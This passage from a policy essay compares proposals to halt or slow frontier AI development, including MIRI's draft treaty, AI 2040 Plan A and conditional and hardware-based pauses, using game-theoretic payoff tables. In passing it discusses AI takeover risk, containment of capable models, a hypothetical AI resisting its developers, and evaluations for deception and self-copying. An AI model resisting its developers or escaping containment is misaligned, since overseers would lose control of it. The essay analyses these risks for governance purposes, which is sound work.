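Authorities would reach clusters of each size at about the time a cluster that size could finish a forbidden training run started on the first day. Article V is stricter and gives states 120 days to register everything, which the appendix implies is too short for the smallest clusters. Satellite images and power consumption reveal the biggest sites. To find the rest, governments would compare sales records with owners' declarations and interview people who build data centres. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough electricity to hide a data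 centre's consumption.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. With 2025 algorithms, training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does, so operators could use slow cables that permit only inference. If inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, its owner has to switch it off. The Technical Body would also monitor chip factories, and the council could cap production so that nobody stockpiles chips for a quick breakout.

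Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using AI. Destroying them would be simpler, and a country that then abandoned the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its chip industry, which would give the others time to intervene. In the assurance game, keeping the chips raises R, the value of mutual restraint, but lowers S, the payoff for a country that holds back while another cheats, because a cheater could move much faster. Keeping them assumes that existing models are harmless enough to leave running. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that these models could do much to advance superintelligence through inference alone. If newer models can do a large part of AI research themselves, stopping training would no longer be enough, and governments would need more invasive controls on inference.

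### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues call a ban on research "normally a bad idea" but consider one unavoidable here. If algorithms kept improving at the usual pace, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. A single discovery could also make this necessary sooner, without warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. An approach to AI unlike today's might need few chips, which would make the rest of the agreement nearly useless.

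The restrictions would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips and chip manufacturing. A division of the Technical Body would decide which of this research governments monitor and which they ban. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would stay legal. The boundary is the least finished part of the draft, which in effect leaves the division to decide what counts as dangerous.

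Verification would depend on monitoring researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. The drafters concede that two or three people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers could evade these measures, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. But they consider the present race worse for liberty because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence.

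### Force, and the right to leave

Article XII allows a state that has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, it must first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, take no territory and stop once the danger is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one and that written limits make abuse harder.

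The acting state doesn't need permission. The council reviews the action afterwards, and because it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. The legal basis is also contestable, because the draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence against armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

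The threat might not restrain the United States and China. The drafters cite three precedents for sabotage and bombing: Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges; the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so each government might doubt that the other would carry one out. The threat would greatly lower T, the payoff from racing alone, for a middling power, but perhaps lower it very little for the two countries whose compliance the agreement most needs.

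A party may leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it must let the others remove or permanently disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure would lead to others. They also know that a state determined to leave might ignore the terms, as North Korea quit the NPT and endured sanctions to build its bomb. The draft omits stronger options, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them.

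### Six stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once, so one appendix lists steps governments could take immediately. The United States could find out where the world's AI chips are, pay for research into chips that report their location and use, and set up a hotline with China. It could also create a team to assess new models, test verification with satellite images, and arrange for AI companies to tell officials confidentially about major advances. Scher and colleagues also urge governments not to build secret data centres, because doing so would make their later promises harder to believe. Most of these steps would be useful even to a government that never joined a halt.

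Another appendix describes one possible series of stages leading to the full agreement. It gives no criteria for moving from one stage to the next, so the last column below is inferred from what the later stages require.

| Stage | The United States and China | Other states | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; begin tracking chips and research | Join early talks | Each power has an inventory of its own chips |
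| 2 | Disclose their most consequential systems and data centres in confidence every year; announce large training runs beforehand | Make voluntary declarations | The disclosures match what the other side's intelligence finds |
| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to verify chip use | Make safety commitments; fund shared research | Both trust the tests and want to stop |
| 4 | Bring the full agreement into force | Join it | The halt holds |
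| 5 | Work on AI alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend, and on social risks such as unemployment | Share in the work | The conditions for lifting the halt are met |
| 6 | Put the solutions into practice and build superintelligence | Take part under continued coordination | |

The first stage would reveal little about either government's intentions because, by Kydd's reasoning, the stakes are too small to deter a government that plans to race. The second stage would reveal more because it exposes data centres to a rival's intelligence services and, in the worst case, its missiles. By the third, both governments have to accept limits that hurt them. The first two stages can put the arrangements for a halt in place without showing that either government wants one.

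### States that stay out

A single project outside the agreement could defeat it. In a post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also describes less direct ways for countries outside the coalition to weaken it. A member could move forbidden research to an outsider's territory, and a few leading researchers who emigrated could give a small programme disproportionate strength. Companies in member states would complain about unregulated competitors and lobby their governments against joining. Each outsider also adds to the cost of monitoring, which burdens small members most.

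States that join would mainly gain access to computing power and safe AI applications, and poorer countries would also get technical help. States that refuse could not import AI chips or the machines that make them, and their own chips would wear out and become obsolete. They could still rent monitored chips inside the coalition, though members could withdraw that access and might also ban imports of their AI services. Citizens of member states would face arrest for helping with banned research anywhere in the world, while the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work, partly to make them more expensive for others to hire. If a state continued banned AI development despite these measures, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to sabotage and seizure.

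Non-parties would find this hard to resist if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine the factories need. Outsiders might eventually compensate with better algorithms, but the team expects this would take many years for a state with few chips. If China stayed out, it would have the best chance of building a rival supply chain. So the treatment of non-parties would work well once the two powers agreed, but it gives them little reason to agree.

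### The belief that has to change

According to Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China was concerned enough about superintelligence as of mid-2025 to accept a halt. They expect leaders who understood the danger to find the will to stop, and think even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. Under the plan, the race therefore becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to halt if the other does, only once both governments have changed their minds.

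Whether 10% is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose a government thinks superintelligence may be controllable, in which case winning the race would be better than a halt, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = −2. If it isn't controllable, building it is a catastrophe worth −16, whoever does it. Averaging the two cases gives how confident the government must be in its rival before it will stop.

| Chance of losing control | Required confidence |
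|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 18% |

With these invented numbers, a government that believes the risk is 10% is barely out of the prisoner's dilemma and still needs to be nearly certain that its rival will halt too. If it values the catastrophe at −100, the same 10% risk lowers the required confidence to 30%. So the claim can be true if a government considers extinction far worse than defeat, but not if it considers them similarly bad. Governments would also have to believe the 10% figure. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything, but most gave a lower figure.

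Several heads of AI companies already accept the danger but have not stopped. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and Elon Musk has said that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues see a collective action problem in which each would stop if the others did. They may be right, but the same behaviour fits a person who fears superintelligence and trusts himself with it more than he trusts his competitors. Learning about the risk would give such a person a reason to try to win the race.

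Governments could draw the same conclusion. MIRI suggests that a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support or a better understanding among policymakers might create the will for a halt. A near miss in which an AI system resisted its own developers would probably help. An incident in which one country's AI crippled another's power grid might instead weaken that will by showing how useful such a system would be. Such an incident would raise T and lower S, and so raise the required confidence.

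Both governments would also have to change their minds at roughly the same time. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a plausible future in which one of the two powers is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has "enough doubt to give it pause". If that doubt means a 5% risk in the example above, the second power keeps racing whatever its rival does. The first must then offer it something in return for its consent or threaten it. The United States also has more to give up, since the drafters admit that it would lose its technological lead under the agreement. All else being equal, the United States would need a stronger belief in the danger than China would.

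*The Coalition* explains why rivals would cooperate by comparing the agreement to a defensive military alliance. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Churchill sided with Stalin against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The paper considers this a closer comparison than nuclear non-proliferation, which limits who has a dangerous technology, because the halt would keep superintelligence from everyone, including the superpowers. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors had argued that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposed alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

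The historical cases show that bitter rivals can cooperate, but they include only alliances that did form. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it in 1941. Most of the other allies on the list were also fighting an enemy whose armies were already on the move. If the first superintelligence is fatal, as MIRI believes, states would have no such warning. The post says that people may find the threat unclear, but that it should become clearer, ideally in time. It also says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A successful halt would keep AI from becoming visibly more dangerous, so after ten years without incident a new government might doubt that the sacrifice was necessary.

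### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a record of several years of solving the problems they take on, and when experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build it. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft gives no measure for any of these conditions. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt going after the other thought the conditions had been met.

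Critics who prefer a controlled slowdown object that this is no real exit plan. Alignment researchers learn by experimenting on capable models, and more capable AI systems could help them with the work. The halt would deny them both, so it might delay the discoveries that are supposed to end it. Meanwhile, the political situation could deteriorate, and some of these critics report that such regimes often collapse in their war games. A halt that broke down after 15 years could leave the world with faster hardware and little more knowledge of how to use it safely.

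Supporters of the halt reply that the council can loosen the rules whenever developers produce convincing evidence of safety, and that people will be better able to judge that evidence once it exists. The Technical Body could also authorise large runs for safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues think that early AI systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy to help solve alignment, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades, because nobody knows how long the work will take and leaders could always end it sooner.

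The reply is reasonable if the agreement holds, since a council that can permit development can end the halt whenever its members agree to, but it is weaker if they don't agree. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the halt and building it first. A government in that position would be back in the original race, with a stronger reason to hurry and possibly no safer way to build superintelligence.

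## AI 2040 Plan A: a verified slowdown instead of a halt

A halt that may last for decades has to survive many changes of government and many disputes between its members. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, describes a plan that would end sooner. The United States and China stop training new models for about a year, then let AI advance at a pace they set and verify together, and reach superintelligence in 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the lead author, Thomas Larsen, said he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

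The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast a race that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year story, but its six authors offer it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American government makes only good choices, while other states act as the authors think they would, including by thwarting the United States when that benefits them. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 in this scenario.

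The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages but is not one of the six, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why they don't want to go slower. One reason is that agreements decay. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A long delay also gives anyone with hidden chips more time to use them. And better chips and algorithms will eventually put dangerous training beyond the reach of inspectors. MIRI would restrict research for that reason, whereas Plan A is meant to be finished before then.

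One of the six argues in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that a slowdown is worth only as much as the safety work people do during it. That work has to concern the kind of AI that developers will build. A long pause before the transformer was invented would have taught researchers little about today's models. A slowdown also lets developers accept a "safety tax", a loss of efficiency in exchange for safety. For example, they could agree to keep models reasoning in text that people can read, even if unreadable reasoning were more efficient, and use more chips to make up the difference. The post puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten well-run years of Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computation, and 20% with no slowdown.

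These are guesses, and they differ a lot among the authors. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, gives Plan A only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. Part of the gap arises because Lifland averages over good and bad ways of carrying out the plan.

### From an election to a pause on training

In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. A year later AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. American officials realise that they can't control AI as long as they are racing, but analysts keep warning that China will take the lead if the United States slows down alone. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts.

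AI 2040 Plan A devotes a lot of effort to making China's agreement believable. Beijing has the same worries about unemployment, social disruption and losing control of AI, and it also fears what the United States might do to it if the United States builds superintelligence first. Since China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. So the Chinese government could prefer the deal to the race even if it thought the risk of extinction was small.

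Both countries have to let the other's inspectors into their data centres, stop training for most of 2029 and eventually publish nearly all their AI research. The United States gives up more because its companies have more secrets and are ahead. China loses the hope of overtaking them with a secret breakthrough.

Most other countries join what the story calls the Consortium by the end of the year. They follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produces, but they have little say. Each government regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and the other governments can see what those companies are doing.

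### Finding the chips

The first checks are crude. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $100 million, must declare them, as must chip factories and other suppliers. Within a year, governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. By Hamamoto's account, they can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or because owners have retired the chips. Satellite images reveal half of the untraced chips. To find the rest, both governments offer amnesty and cash to owners who come forward.

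By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. The often-quoted 98.5% figure comes from Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, where he takes it to mean that the United States could see at least 98.5% of China's chips. That is more reassuring than Plan A's estimates, which describe hidden chips as a share of the world's total. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, a project that hid 0.5% of the world's total would be hiding 5% of China's.

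Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need equipment to monitor what the chips are doing. Alexander says this equipment would take one to two years to develop, and that he has recommended grants for organisations working on it. In the story, both sides install devices that detect training in each other's data centres during 2029, and development resumes in 2030. That schedule matches the lower end of his estimate, or the upper end if engineers start before there is a deal. The price is less of a problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from July 2026, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

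### A ceiling that rises until 2035

In Plan A, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others train new models in monitored data centres from 2030. The United States and China set a limit on the models' capabilities and raise it together. Both governments want progress to come mainly from more chips and as little as possible from better algorithms, because a government can guard or switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has leaked. World computing power reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, more than 200 times the 2029 total.

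The economy therefore keeps growing rapidly during the slowdown, with real output rising by about 50% in 2032 alone. A review by Bayesian Investor puts American growth at a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039 and calls the forecast high, though more plausible than most. The United States pays every adult a dividend funded by fees on computing power and robots. Accounts of the scenario, which has been revised since July, differ on the amounts but agree that the dividend reaches about a million dollars a year or more by 2035. They also differ on employment. In the 80,000 Hours account, only 8% of Americans still have a job by 2036–37, while Hamamoto gives an employment rate of 17% for 2038.

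Growth like this could start another race. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow ninefold in ten years. So the parties limit growth to one doubling a year and confine most AI-driven industry to special zones that all of them can inspect.

In 2035 they stop raising the ceiling, because the best models now match top human experts in every field. The models can do alignment research, but nobody yet knows whether they are trustworthy, so safety depends on keeping them contained. Their data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. AI 2040 Plan A does not expect any of this to contain a superintelligence.

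By 2040 researchers trust the models enough to give them more authority, and regulators begin to allow a careful advance to superintelligence. In Alexander's telling, human governments still make policy, but aligned AI controls the nuclear weapons and can refuse to launch them for a would-be dictator. The date is flexible, and Kokotajlo says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. In that case Plan A would become the open-ended halt it was supposed to avoid, but in a world with AI systems as capable as its best scientists and vastly more chips.

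### Publishing the research

The least familiar part of the deal is "total research transparency". Developers would publish their training code, algorithms and safety methods, and outsiders could see what goes on in research data centres. The finished models and customers' conversations with them would stay secret.

Kokotajlo's case for research transparency is partly domestic. If a few companies are going to control huge numbers of AI workers, he thinks the public should know what values those workers have. Outside researchers could also spot dangerous methods. The main benefit for the agreement itself is that governments can compare their rules and settle differences without handing secrets to a central agency. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a supporter of the idea describes each side taking the time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners,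 which is close to the assurance game.

But anyone running a secret project can also read the published research. *Five counterintuitive insights* compares full transparency with two more guarded versions. In one, inspectors work in isolation and pass on agreed safety information. In the other, they can send out almost nothing.

| Policy | Share of AI progress that secret projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
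|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 7% | 0% |

AI 2040 Plan A chooses the first option because it expects regulators to make much better decisions with the extra information. The choice depends on slowing algorithmic progress, since each published improvement helps any secret project. Transparency might itself slow progress somewhat, because a company has less reason to pay for an improvement that its competitors can copy within weeks. Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research, so the plan adds public subsidies for it.

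A reader of the announcement objected that a company would still profit from being first. Nevin Freeman, host of the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, raised a related point with Larsen and his co-author Romeo Dean: the chance to publish a discovery motivates researchers more than keeping it secret does. Dean found this compelling and conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulation.

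Another reader guessed that regulation would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method, and the Indian regulator lets it through. Academics notice that the company's model seems unusually capable. By the time an overworked American agency raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over an obscure measurement. He preferred to control chips and chip factories, which inspectors can count. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team suggests writing a version of the scenario that limits chips instead of algorithms, and grants that it would be easier to enforce.

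### What a secret project could do

AI 2040 Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. Its median estimate is about 0.5%, or roughly 1.5 million H100s. It expects that a secret American project could hide a similar share, but this estimate is based on less research.

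Going by the figures in MIRI's draft, a cluster of this size could complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 minutes, if all the chips could work together efficiently. Plan A tolerates it because it judges a secret project by its size relative to the legal ones, which have around 200 times as many chips when the deal starts and keep adding more. If the cheater can't add any, its share of world computing power falls from 0.5% to about 0.002% by 2034. Alexander reports that Plan A expects such a project to need more than ten years, until around 2040 or later, to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The hope is that better ways of detecting cheats, including reliable lie detectors, will have exposed it by then.

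The margin is thin and depends on nobody finding a shortcut. One reader thought that researchers who were free to publish would probably find an algorithm that made superintelligence possible on modest hardware. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* was that sudden leaps that work with far less computing power than the leaders use have been rare. Keeping such an algorithm secret wouldn't solve the problem between governments, because even if only American and Chinese officials knew of it, each government could run it without telling the other.

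*Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20%. A state might also sign the agreement just to slow its rival, and cheat from the first day. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought states would always have an incentive to cheat. However dangerous two governments consider AI, he argued, each can gain power over the other by building something slightly stronger than the treaty allows. Fear would make them agree on a lower limit, but they would still want to exceed it.

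The temptation to cheat depends on what happens to a cheater who fails. Suppose that honest membership is worth 4, and that a failed cheat ends the deal and returns everyone to the race, which is worth 2. With a 20% chance of success, cheating is the better choice only if winning is worth more than 12. With a 40% chance, winning need only be worth more than 7. The 40% figure may be more accurate for a determined cheater, because Plan A's 20% estimate already allows for the possibility that nobody tries. If a failed project goes unnoticed, the cheater keeps the benefits of membership and has lost very little, so the deterrent is mostly the chance of getting caught.

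Signing in bad faith would also do less to slow the rival than the objection suggests. Until 2035 the legal projects keep advancing with far more chips than the cheater has, so the cheater falls further behind and can catch up only during the pause. In a complete halt, it could start catching up at once. For this reason, one of Plan A's authors hesitated when a reader proposed destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. He thought the idea might be at least as good as Plan A, but that 100,000 hidden chips, which would hardly matter under Plan A, could be decisive once the rest were destroyed. The reader replied that spies would probably find such a project, and that the other powers, having just destroyed their own factories, would bomb it.

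### If the deal breaks down

AI 2040 Plan A expresses more concern about open collapse than about secret cheating. It gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously decaying within ten years. By then the world would have far more chips than in 2029 (critics call them "dry tinder"), and a renewed race could go much faster than the one the deal had stopped.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, neither country could defend them, so each would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Kokotajlo also suggests switches that let each country disable the other's data centres. Both sides would then fall back on agreed reserves of older chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

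This should discourage either state from abandoning the agreement, because the one that left would lose its new chips too. It would also protect a state that had kept its promises, since its rival couldn't race ahead with ten years' worth of extra hardware. But both governments would have to place their most valuable industry within easy reach of their main adversary, and a president would have to defend that to voters. Destroying the chips also wouldn't erase what people had learned. After ten years of published research, dozens of companies would know how to build AI near the frontier, so the United States would regain its lead in chips but not in ideas.

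### Who keeps the lead

China would probably want equal access to the best AI, a say over the pace of AI development and the right to inspect American data centres. An American president would have trouble getting any of these terms past Congress. If the deal instead kept the United States permanently ahead, Beijing might see it as containment, like the chip export controls it already resents.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that one of the plan's aims is to let other companies and countries catch up, because he thinks a monopoly on powerful AI would be terrible wherever it was. He thinks inspection is the most likely sticking point. In two shorter stories in *AI 2040*, one where the United States uses part of its lead to work on safety and one where it sabotages Chinese AI, talks fail because Washington won't let China verify US compliance.

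He argues that the American lead is worth less than Americans think. He compares the deal to nuclear non-proliferation, in which the leading power also restrained itself to get an agreement. But he thinks a country's AI, unlike its nuclear weapons, would probably turn on it under present conditions. A president also couldn't use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, while superintelligence would be very useful for that. So Americans have reasons to want the deal that don't depend on trusting China. He expects the two governments to work together, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Second World War even while the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project.

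Whether this is enough depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race, and that losing it and an AI takeover are both worth nothing. The table gives the smallest share of the deal's benefits that each country should accept, for different beliefs about the chance of avoiding a takeover. The first row uses Lifland's estimates, and the others are invented.

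| Chance of avoiding a takeover | Least the United States accepts | Least China accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Race 25%, deal 72% | 28% | 7% |
| Race 60%, deal 80% | 60% | 15% |
| Race 90%, deal 95% | 76% | 19% |

If both governments believed Lifland, they could split the benefits equally and still each be far better off than in a race. In the last row, both can still gain from a deal, but only if the United States gets between 76% and 81% of the benefits, which Beijing would have good reason to call containment. So the bargaining problem mostly disappears if Washington is as frightened as the authors are, and in the story it is, because they wrote the American government as wise.

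Even so, Plan A makes some concessions to American politics. Around 2035, each American gets a dividend of about a million dollars, while people in other countries get an average of $9,000. Plan A calls this "a concession to political reality" and does not consider it fair.

AI 2040 Plan A puts the United States in an assurance game, in which it prefers mutual restraint (R) to racing alone (T). It doesn't assume the same of China. The agreement is supposed to work even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can, so it is designed to change the payoffs. With nearly all chips under inspection, a cheater would have little to race with, which lowers T. The other side would keep almost all of its computing power, which raises S, the payoff for being cheated. Publishing research raises R for China, which gets American methods without stealing them. It also lowers T for both countries,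 since neither can use an improvement openly and keep it to itself.

Sharing research also lowers R for the United States, unless its government values the lower risk of disaster more than its lead. No inspection system can settle which matters more to that government. The terms that bring China in also make the deal harder for Washington to accept, and AI 2040 Plan A relies mainly on growing alarm about AI to overcome that reluctance.

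They individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, or 5–20% if something similar counts, and most consider an all-out race more probable. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a frightened government would do what the plan calls for. Because AI companies are so unpopular, he expected that a president who believed in superintelligence would sooner nationalise them than share their research with China.

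Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. A president could then act without first negotiating a treaty, but this works only while China is behind. The closer Chinese developers came to the frontier, the less an American slowdown would hold them back, and the United States might lose its lead before China had agreed to anything.

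## A pause triggered by evaluators and a pause built into chips

Plan A can't start until both governments are frightened. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, requires less of states. They would agree in advance on when to stop developing AI, and continue until then. The "hardwired pause", from a working paper that more than two dozen researchers released in October 2026, would instead stop the training of new frontier models at once and gradually replace the world's AI chips with chips that can't train them. Under the treaty, states have to trust evaluators to recognise the danger in time, whereas under the hardwired pause they have to trust a count of existing chips and the inspection of a small number of factories.

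### Who would order the pause

Under the treaty, developers who train a model with more than a certain number of FLOP must undergo rigorous oversight. Auditors examine the model, the company's information security and its governance, meaning how it decides which risks to take. All three audits are needed because thieves could copy a poorly secured model and strip out its safeguards, and managers could ignore bad test results. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, oversees the audits and can pause development if it judges the risks unacceptable.

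The threshold only selects models for closer examination. Most international proposals set it lower than national governments have. Scholefield and colleagues list figures from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, whereas the Biden administration required American developers to report only above 10^26. Several proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may train models, and some add a third, above which nobody may. Critics point out that the link between computation and ability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature, so a dangerous model might fall below any of these thresholds.

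Above the threshold, much depends on evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, carry out cyberattacks, deceive people, help someone obtain weapons, do AI research or copy itself to other computers. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes what could follow a bad result. The developer stops certain research and development, and other developers stop related work when they hear of the dangerous ability. They resume only after they have studied the ability and put adequate safeguards in place. The scheme was written for companies, but the treaty gives the decision to public institutes, which don't lose revenue when they order a pause.

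### Why a government that doubts the danger might sign

International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reported in December that Chinese AI researchers had pushed back against calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, and preferred targeted safeguards. A government that shared this view would reject an immediate halt, but it might accept a conditional one if it expected the condition never to be met, since it would pay for little besides audits. A government that feared superintelligence could sign the same text because it expected the pause to happen.

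Suppose each government gains 20 from stopping a dangerous race in time, loses 6 in benefits from a pause if advanced AI would have been safe, and loses 0.5 from the audits. The table compares each policy with an unrestricted race, assuming every state complies. In the last column, the institutes miss half of the real dangers and wrongly order a pause in 10% of the safe cases.

| Government's estimate of the danger | Immediate halt | Treaty with a perfect trigger | Treaty with an unreliable trigger |
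|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.7 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| 20% | −0.8 | +3.5 | +1.0 |
| 50% | +7.0 | +9.5 | +4.2 |

All three governments gain from the treaty if the trigger is perfect, and even the most worried one prefers it to an immediate halt. But if the trigger is unreliable, the sceptical government stays out and the most worried one prefers to halt at once. Governments that disagree about the danger can therefore still sign, but only if they trust the institutes to find out which of them is right.

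### The argument moves to the trigger

Evaluators don't claim to be that reliable. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result, and nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might cause harm. A worrying result is also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model without a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that does well on the test isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, it might answer biology questions perfectly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

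Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti has argued that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. If they must, and no test can provide it, the pause begins almost at once and the treaty becomes a halt. If the institutes must prove danger instead, the pause may never come. The sceptical government and the worried one would each ask for the burden of proof that leads to the policy it already wanted.

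Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would persuade policymakers and designing tests to produce it. One example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon with an AI system's help. Governments could agree on such a trial before they knew whose model would fail it first. A test for loss of control would be harder to design, because the most convincing demonstration might be the catastrophe itself.

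They would also have to agree on whose institutes decide. Scholefield and colleagues list the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having set up an institute or something similar by early 2025. China is not on the list, so it would want its own evaluators in the network before it let the network stop a Chinese company. If every institute had to agree, the United States and China could each veto a pause on their own developers, as they could in MIRI's council. Under majority voting, a government that lost a vote might leave, and it would gain most by leaving when its developers had the strongest model.

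Under the treaty, states don't have to hold back until the pause begins, and by then cheating may have become easier. *AI breakout time* takes its measure from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. The post argues that AI models already help researchers build better ones, so the last stretch towards dangerous abilities will go faster than the one before it. The higher governments set the threshold for a pause, the less time a cheater needs to get from there to dangerous abilities.

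With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, each government needs 50% confidence that the other will comply. If the pause begins when a cheater could finish building superintelligence within weeks, T might rise to 3.5 and S fall to −2, which raises the required confidence to 89%. Clear evidence of danger lowers it. If the evidence persuades both governments that the race is disastrous even for the winner, so that T is 1, P is −1 and S is still −2, they need only 25%. The institutes would have to find evidence strong enough to frighten both governments while inspectors still have time to work, and they may not.

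### What an inference-only chip can and cannot do

Under the hardwired pause, governments would stop the production of "training-capable" chips, such as Nvidia's, and have factories produce inference-only chips instead. The pause wouldn't depend on evidence about a particular model. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both of UC Berkeley, co-wrote the proposal with others and explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

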